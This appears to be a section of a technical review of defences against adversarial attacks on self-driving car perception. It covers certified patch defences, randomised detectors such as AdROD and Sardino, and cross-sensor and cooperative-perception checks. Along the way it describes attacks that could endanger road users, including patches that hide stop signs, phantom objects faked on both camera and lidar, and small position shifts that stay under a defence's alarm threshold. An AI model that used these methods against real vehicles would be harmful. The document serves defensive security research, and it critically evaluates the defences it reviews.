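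Testing has since become more common but remains patchy. Wu and colleagues ran two kinds of adaptive attack on their own detector, but none on the filters they compared it with.

### A guarantee from double masking

Certified defences try to prove that no attack of a given kind, including new ones, can succeed on certain images. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test images on which the model's answer is correct and provably no patch of a stated size can change it, whatever the patch's content or position. If this share is 60%, an attacker who knows everything about the defence cannot push accuracy on the test set below 60% with such a patch.

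The best-known method, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image with blank squares. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German traffic signs with 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid. The masks overlap, so at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. The method then works like this:

1. Classify the image 36 times, each time with a different mask.
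2. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn.
4. If one of these minority answers stays the same under every second mask, return it. If none does, return the majority answer.

The guarantee applies to images that the model classifies correctly under every possible pair of masks. If someone puts a patch on a sign in such an image, the mask that hides the patch gives the right answer, and adding a second mask doesn't change it. A mask that leaves the patch visible may give a wrong answer, but that answer changes when a second mask hides the patch. The wrong answer therefore fails step 4, and the method returns the right one.

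Checking the guarantee takes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 runs of the model, one for each pair of masks, counting each mask alone as a pair with itself. Classifying an image takes between 36 and 666 runs. Even the minimum, 36λ, is more than five times the Xavier's allowance. Xiang and colleagues estimate that certified defences usually require 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model.

The method is also poorly suited to traffic signs. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With an ordinary ResNet-50, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of the signs. Training the network on signs with pairs of masks over them raised this to 60.0%, but accuracy on clean images with the defence applied fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. This training also requires the carmaker to retrain the model, which a filter was supposed to avoid.

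The certificate also guarantees little about the image in front of the car. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking defences can never certify an image that already contains a successful patch, because the certificate requires the masked answers to match the unmasked one. MRCert can certify such images, but it checks up to four masks at once. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 combinations of one to four masks, so checking them one after another at 15 ms each would take almost 17 minutes. On ImageNet, MRCert certified 35.1% of images in the presence of a small patch.

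### Cheaper certificates

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer, larger masks. With 16 masks instead of 36, the number of mask pairs falls from 666 to 136. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which certifies models that label several objects in one image, lost at most two points of average precision from this change. Its guarantees weaken when the patch covers 8% or more of the image.

A defence can save more time if it only raises an alarm, without trying to recover the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tests such a method, HiCert, on ImageNet. Using 4 masks instead of 36 cut the time per image from 155 to about 20 ms (roughly 38λ to 5λ), but raised false alarms by about 5%. The shorter time would fit the Xavier's allowance, but the car would still need a way to respond to an alarm.

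*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two rounds of masking with one, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Its masks cover every possible patch position exactly k times. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the method returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, its reported certified accuracy is 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

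Neither the claimed reduction in model runs nor the guarantee is convincing. For that experiment, their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 runs PatchCleanser needs in the worst case. The rule for choosing the label also seems to miss a case. A mask that covers most of a patch may disable it too, so with k = 6 the right label might appear ten times instead of six. The method would then return the majority label, which could be wrong.

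PatchCURE saves time by repeating only part of the network. Each feature in the early layers sees just a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of them. Along one side of the image, that number is at most

(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the area each feature sees, and s the distance between neighbouring areas. With p = 32, r = 32 and s = 16 pixels, a patch corrupts at most four features in each direction. The early layers run once, and the double masking happens on their output, so only the remaining layers have to run many times.

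In the fastest version, those remaining layers are so small that the defence runs about as fast as an ordinary vision transformer. It certifies over 18 percentage points more images than earlier fast defences, but restricting the early layers to small regions of the image reduces accuracy. The developer also has to change and retrain the model.

These methods all certify classifiers, but a car needs an object detector. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) divides the image along vertical and horizontal lines, blanks out one side at a time, runs the detector on what remains and merges the duplicate boxes. For some objects, it can prove that no patch within the stated limits will hide them. Because the detector stays the same, a carmaker could add ObjectSeeker to an existing system that has enough computing power.

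In the benchmark's test with one patch per scene, ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of 69%, compared with 87% for NutNet, which offers no guarantee. The computation ObjectSeeker needs rises exponentially with the number of patches it has to allow for. Its guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who adds a second patch unless the carmaker has provided enough computing power for that case in advance.

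## Randomised models and checks across frames and sensors

A filter treats every image the same way, so an attacker can spend months designing a patch that gets past it. A developer can make this harder by changing the model while the car is driving, which is called a moving target defence. It works because adversarial examples often fail against models other than the ones the attacker used to design them.

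Retraining is a slow way to get new models. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, retraining 20 small traffic-sign classifiers took 45 minutes, so a car could do it only while parked.

### Sardino: new classifiers for every frame

Song, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Sardino*, replaced retraining with a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. For each traffic sign that a detector has found and cropped out of the image, the system works as follows:

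1. Feed random numbers to the hypernetwork, which turns them into up to 100 different classifiers.
2. Run all the classifiers on the sign.
3. If enough of them agree, accept the majority's answer.
4. Otherwise, treat the image as suspicious and ask a human operator.

Generating a classifier took about 0.1 ms on the Xavier, over a million times faster than retraining one. The generated classifiers were 94.6% to 96.9% accurate on German traffic signs, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained one.

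More classifiers give better protection but take longer. Sardino therefore checks how busy the GPU is, predicts the delay and picks the largest number of classifiers that should meet the deadline. On Singapore roads, the average time per frame was 33.0 ms, against a target of 33 ms. With the average at the target, many frames finish slightly late, which is acceptable only if the deadline leaves some slack.

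At a false alarm rate of about 2%, Sardino stopped 88% of adversarial patches and 96% of FGSM attacks. But the patches fooled an undefended classifier on only 33% of signs, which Sardino cut to about 12%. Sardino also counts every image flagged as suspicious as a success, assuming the operator will classify it correctly. Nobody can do that within 33 ms in a moving car. If a sign is in view for 50 frames, a 2% false alarm rate means about one false alarm per sign.

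The protection depends on keeping the current classifiers secret. When Song and colleagues gave the attacker the exact set in use, 52% of attacks succeeded at a false alarm rate of 1.1%.

Constantly changing the classifiers also makes a safety engineer's work harder. Testing a set of 100 classifiers on 4,410 images took 7.2 seconds, so a car cannot test each set before using it for a single frame. Reconstructing an accident is easier, because the car only has to store the random numbers, about 5.5 MB per hour.

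Sardino protects the classifiers but not the detector in front of them. If a patch hides a sign from the detector, the classifiers never receive the sign's image.

### How AdROD generates whole detectors

AdROD, the randomised defence from Wu and colleagues, applies the same idea to the detector. An ordinary hypernetwork would be far too large for this, with 635 million weights of its own to generate the roughly 7 million of YOLO-small. AdROD keeps the original detector and generates only a small correction to each layer:

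Θ′ = Θ + B · A

Here Θ holds the layer's original weights, and A and B are narrow matrices like Lorica's, except that the hypernetwork produces them from random noise. This shrinks the hypernetwork to about 10 million weights, which is easy to store on a Jetson but too much for an STM32N6.

Training takes about 10 hours on one graphics card. It uses only ordinary images, so the developer doesn't have to guess which patches an attacker will choose. The loss rewards accurate detection and penalises generated detectors whose weights are too similar.

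Varying the weights alone did not help much, because a strong patch still fooled most of the generated detectors. AdROD therefore also shuffles the pixels within each 4-by-4 block of the image, using the same order in every block but a different order for each colour. The random noise that produces a detector's weights also sets its shuffling order, so each detector learns to detect objects in images scrambled in its own way. Sixteen pixels can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and a patch that relies on fine detail looks different under each.

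The table shows how the parts contribute against one attack on stop signs, with ten generated detectors.

| Version | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy (mAP50) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 72.8% | 56.2% |
| Random weights only | 61.3% | 54.4% |
| Shuffling only | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Both, keeping every detection | 19.5% | 42.4% |
| Both, with fusion by disagreement | 19.5% | 54.1% |

The large loss of clean accuracy in the fourth row comes from keeping everything that any of the ten detectors reports, including mistakes. Raising the confidence threshold would remove the mistakes, but also the patched stop sign, which the detectors tend to report with low confidence.

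AdROD separates the two by measuring how much the detectors disagree. A patch usually fools only some of the detectors, but they tend to make the same mistakes about a harmless shadow. For example, three detectors might give a patched sign scores of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.20, and a shadow scores of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.40. The shadow has the higher average, but the variance of the sign's scores is 13 times as large. AdROD keeps all detections with at least 0.5 confidence, plus weaker ones at the ten places where the detectors disagree most. It then adds the original detector's results, which restores nearly all the lost accuracy without making the attack more successful.

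Ten attacks on stop signs, people, traffic lights and cars succeeded 9% to 29% of the time against AdROD, compared with 38% to 91% against the undefended detector. Unlike adversarial training on stop signs, AdROD protected the detection of people about as well as the detection of signs.

### Always on or on demand

AdROD can run its ten generated detectors on every image or only on demand. In the on-demand mode, the original detector runs alone while a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, uses each object's position, size and speed to predict where it should appear next. A real object normally disappears gradually, by shrinking, leaving the edge of the image or passing behind something. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD starts the generated detectors one at a time and stops as soon as one of them finds it.

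| Mode on the Jetson AGX Xavier | Time per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 13.11λ | 5.4 |
| On demand, no attack | 1.03λ | 68.7 |
| On demand, average under attack | 5.08λ | 13.9 |
| On demand, all ten detectors needed | 13.1λ | about 5 |

Nearly all of this time goes into running the detectors. Generating one takes only 0.17λ and shuffling its image 0.04λ.

AdROD's always-on mode takes about 185 ms per image, nearly twice the 100 ms limit. With K detectors it takes (1.148K + 1.63)λ, so four would take 6.2λ and just fit within the limit. However, AdROD becomes less robust with fewer than ten detectors when it protects YOLO-small. When it protects Faster R-CNN, a different type of detector, the attack success rate was 9% to 10% with two, three or four detectors, with no clear difference between them.

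Wu and colleagues conclude that AdROD's on-demand mode meets the 100 ms deadline because it averages 13.9 images a second under attack. But each detector adds 1.21λ to the basic 1.03λ, so the mode stays within the 6.7λ that the deadline allows only if one of the first four detectors finds the missing object.

### Outdoor tests and simulated stops

In the main outdoor test, a car approached a stop sign with a printed patch from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector until the car was 12 metres away. It then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Averaged over the approach, the attack success rate was 2.5% with AdROD always on and 5.8% with it on demand. The conditions suited the on-demand mode, because the car had tracked the sign for eight metres before the patch started to work.

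An independent vehicle-security challenge provided a harder test, in which a wide-angle camera recorded the approach at 20 km/h and made the sign look smaller. The stronger patch fooled the undefended detector in 75.9% of frames, the detector with AdROD always on in 31.0%, and the detector with AdROD on demand in 34.5%. These percentages match 22, 9 and 10 frames out of 29, so the test was probably very short. The results support the claim that AdROD helps on an unfamiliar camera, but they do not show precisely how much.

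A car can still stop when its detector misses the sign in a third of the frames, as long as it detects the sign often enough to confirm it. In simulations with perception running 20 times a second, neither the always-on mode nor the on-demand mode missed a stop at up to 35 km/h, while the undefended car did worse at higher speeds. At 40 km/h, the always-on mode still missed none and the on-demand mode occasionally missed one.

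Only the on-demand mode began to fail at 40 km/h when perception slowed down, because of its three-frame wait. At 30 images a second, the wait lasts 0.1 seconds and the car travels 1.1 metres. At five images a second, it lasts 0.6 seconds and the car travels 6.7 metres, more than half the distance over which the patch works.

The always-on mode missed no stops even at five images a second, which is roughly its speed on the Xavier. However, a stationary sign leaves more time to react than a child who runs into the road.

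### When the alarm fails to go off

The on-demand mode can detect an object's disappearance only if it tracked the object first. If a stop sign comes into view around a bend at ten metres, a patch may hide it from the first frame onwards. The tracker then has no record of the sign, so the ten generated detectors stay off. Wu and colleagues suggest running them periodically as a fallback. A full run once a second would take about a fifth of the GPU's time on the Xavier, and the image processed in that run would miss its deadline.

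False alarms also use a lot of resources. Detectors sometimes report a nonexistent object for a few frames, then stop. AdROD may treat this as an attack and search for the object, but none of the generated detectors can find it, so AdROD runs all ten on every image, at 13.1λ, until it stops searching and issues a warning. An attacker could try to trigger this search by briefly projecting a fake sign, although nobody has reported testing it.

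Reducing the wait from three frames to one lowered the attack success rate outdoors from 5.8% to 3.3%, but ordinary flickering in the detections then triggered the defence almost every time. Waiting five frames raised the success rate to 7.9%.

AdROD is also designed only for attacks that hide real objects. It cannot reject a phantom sign that all its detectors identify as real.

### How strong were the adaptive attacks?

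A printed patch stays the same from frame to frame, so its designer needs it to fool most of the detectors the hypernetwork could produce, without having to predict which ones the car will generate next. Anyone who steals the hypernetwork can generate as many of these detectors as they like and test patches on them.

Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who had the hypernetwork. Optimising a patch against two generated detectors raised the attacker's success rate from 19.5% to 25.7%, but with ten detectors the rate fell to 15.3%. A different attack, which also tried to make the detectors agree so that AdROD would not detect the sign, had a success rate below 25.7%.

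In the ten-detector test, the optimisation evidently failed to find a good patch. The patch also fooled the original, undefended detector only 22% of the time, compared with 73% for a patch made without any knowledge of AdROD, although more information should not make a competent attacker weaker. The optimisation averaged the loss over the detectors, an approach that Dbouk and Shanbhag found too weak against randomised classifiers. A longer search, or one that handles the detectors differently, could do better, so 25.7% is best read as a lower limit on what an adaptive attacker can achieve.

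Changing the detectors on every frame is more useful against an intruder who can copy weights from the car's memory, because the copy is out of date almost immediately. It also helps against adversarial patches, since a patch that fools the detectors on one frame may fail against those used on the next.

### Checks between frames and cameras

A car can also look for inconsistencies without generating new models. Cameras should show the same objects where their views overlap, and two images taken a twentieth of a second apart should be nearly identical.

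Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, trained a small network to check images from three cameras against one another and against the previous set. It has 1.1 million weights and takes 0.16 ms on a Quadro RTX 5000, a workstation graphics card. Even if a Jetson took 20 times as long, the check would add only about 0.2λ on the Xavier.

The researchers tested it in a driving simulator against three attacks on the cameras: blur from sound waves that shake the image stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and faint noise that creates ghost objects. It identified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it had trained on the same three attacks, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle new ones. Two methods that look for anything unusual, without training on attacks, recognised the blur but could not reliably tell the ghost objects or the stripes from normal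 images. All three attacks also disturb the camera image itself, whereas a patch on a stop sign looks the same to every camera and in every frame, which leaves fewer inconsistencies for a check to detect.

Some monitoring needs no extra model. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran five kinds of attack on small Jetson-class cars and found that each left a different pattern in the steering, processing time and frame rate. For example, flooding or delaying the camera feed lowered the frame rate, while projecting false lane lines changed the steering but not the timing.

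These measurements take almost no resources to collect, but they mostly reveal attacks that run on the car's own computer. PGD stood out partly because it slowed that computer down, whereas a patch prepared elsewhere uses none of the car's processing time. The steering is also harder to judge on a real road than on a test track, where the researchers knew which way the car should go.

### Camera, lidar and radar

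Sensors that work in different ways should be harder to fool together. A sticker changes what a camera sees but hardly affects radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Carmakers often combine the sensors in one model, a method called sensor fusion, but this model may still rely on a sensor under attack.

The evidence is against that assumption. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine a camera with radar. Moderate blur or distortion of the camera image made them much worse at finding objects or judging distances, even though the radar data were untouched. Attacks on the radar did less damage, probably because the models get most of their information from the camera and use the sparse radar points only as a supplement.

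Sahu and colleagues saw something similar with Transfuser, a driving model that uses lidar as well as cameras. Its driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Blurring every camera image cut the score from 100 to 0.13, and blurring one image in eleven cut it to 36. Each score comes from a single simulated route, so the exact values depend on chance, but chance probably doesn't explain a drop of that size.

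Zhou and colleagues recommend checking explicitly whether the sensors agree and reducing the weight of an unreliable one. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) gives a working example for cars that locate themselves with lidar. The defence calculates the car's speed and direction separately from the lidar and from the motion sensors. If false laser signals produce a lidar estimate of 5 metres a second while the motion sensors give 11, the difference exceeds a threshold and the car navigates by the motion sensors alone. Errors in this navigation build up as the car drives, so it can work during a short attack but cannot replace lidar for a whole journey.

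An object detector is harder to check this way, because disagreement between sensors is normal. Radar may miss a cardboard box that the camera detects, and at night the camera may miss a pedestrian whom the lidar detects. With only two sensors, a disagreement also doesn't show which one is wrong. An attacker who can fool one sensor can stop a car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, or hide an obstacle from a car that brakes only when both do.

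### Fooling several sensors at once

Cross-checks fail if the attacker can make the sensors agree. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that someone who knows how two measurements relate can often design false ones that match.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted a fake car or pedestrian 20 to 40 metres ahead in the camera image and added matching points to the lidar data. The perception system reported the fake object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%).

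However, they edited recorded data and used no physical equipment. A real attacker would need to project an infrared image onto the road and inject false laser returns at the matching place within one lidar scan of about 100 ms, while the target car is moving. The fake objects were also copies of real ones from other scenes, so a detector would be expected to recognise them. The experiment shows that sensors can agree on an object that does not exist, but it does not show that an attacker could cause this from the roadside.

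An attacker who uses a physical object doesn't have to coordinate the timing of attacks on different sensors, because all the sensors observe the same object. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2021 study in which 3D-printed objects evaded every camera and lidar fusion detector tested, and a 2024 study that attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single object. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) designs such objects using only the confidence scores that detectors return, and reports that they also work on other perception systems. A consistency check is little use against these objects because the sensors all miss them, which leaves no disagreement to detect.

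Attackers can also change the timing of sensor data without altering the contents, an approach studied in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025). If the lidar data arrive 100 ms later than the car assumes, a vehicle approaching at a relative speed of 80 km/h appears 2.2 metres from where the camera shows it. Signed timestamps from the sensors would help, provided the attacker cannot also change the sensors' clocks.

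### Cars that share what they see

Cars can extend their view by exchanging sensor data over radio, for instance to detect a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. In many designs, each car sends feature maps, the intermediate results of its neural network, and the receiving car merges them with its own. This gives the receiver more views to compare, but also lets a dishonest participant send it false data.

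Earlier defences check for large contradictions, such as a reported car where another vehicle's sensors show empty space. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, evade these defences by slightly shifting the reported position of a real car. One defence raises an alarm when the contradictory area exceeds about 2.7 square metres, but shifting a four-metre car half a metre sideways creates a contradiction of only two square metres. When the attacker repeats this over several frames, the victim's tracker registers the neighbouring car as changing lanes. In a simulator, the attack caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases. Shifting the reported position of a real obstacle out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases.

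Their own defence, PoseGuard, concentrates on the objects that matter:

1. Select the objects whose predicted path comes close to the car's own.
2. Compare the merged result for each object with what the car's own sensors show, and continue only if they differ.
3. Compare the feature maps from all the cars inside that object's box, and raise an alarm if one stands out.

Comparing the feature maps only inside the box makes the attack easier to detect. The attack changes less than 0.04% of the whole map, so it barely affects a comparison of complete maps.

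PoseGuard takes less than 5 ms on a server with an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU. If a Jetson took ten times as long, the check would use half of the 100 ms limit. At a 5% false positive rate, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the driving attacks on simulated data, while the earlier defences detected at most 13%. On data from real vehicles, it detected only 49% to 53%. At ten checks a second, a 5% false positive rate produces one false alarm every two seconds for each object that reaches the last step, which is far too often for the vehicle to brake each time.

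PoseGuard mainly detects that the attacker has amplified the false features to outweigh those from honest cars. An attacker who knows this can leave the false features at normal strength. In tests on single simulated frames, the unamplified attack still moved the target car to roughly the chosen place in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of these attacks. Zhang and colleagues accept that their defence limits the attacker's options without removing the threat.

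Signatures don't help, because the attacker takes part with a valid identity. Attestation could show that the sender runs approved software, but Zhang and colleagues consider it too slow for messages that arrive 10 to 20 times a second. A car could instead attest once at the start of a journey and sign its later messages from inside the TEE. The sender's perception model would also have to run in the TEE, or an intruder could alter the features before the TEE signs them.
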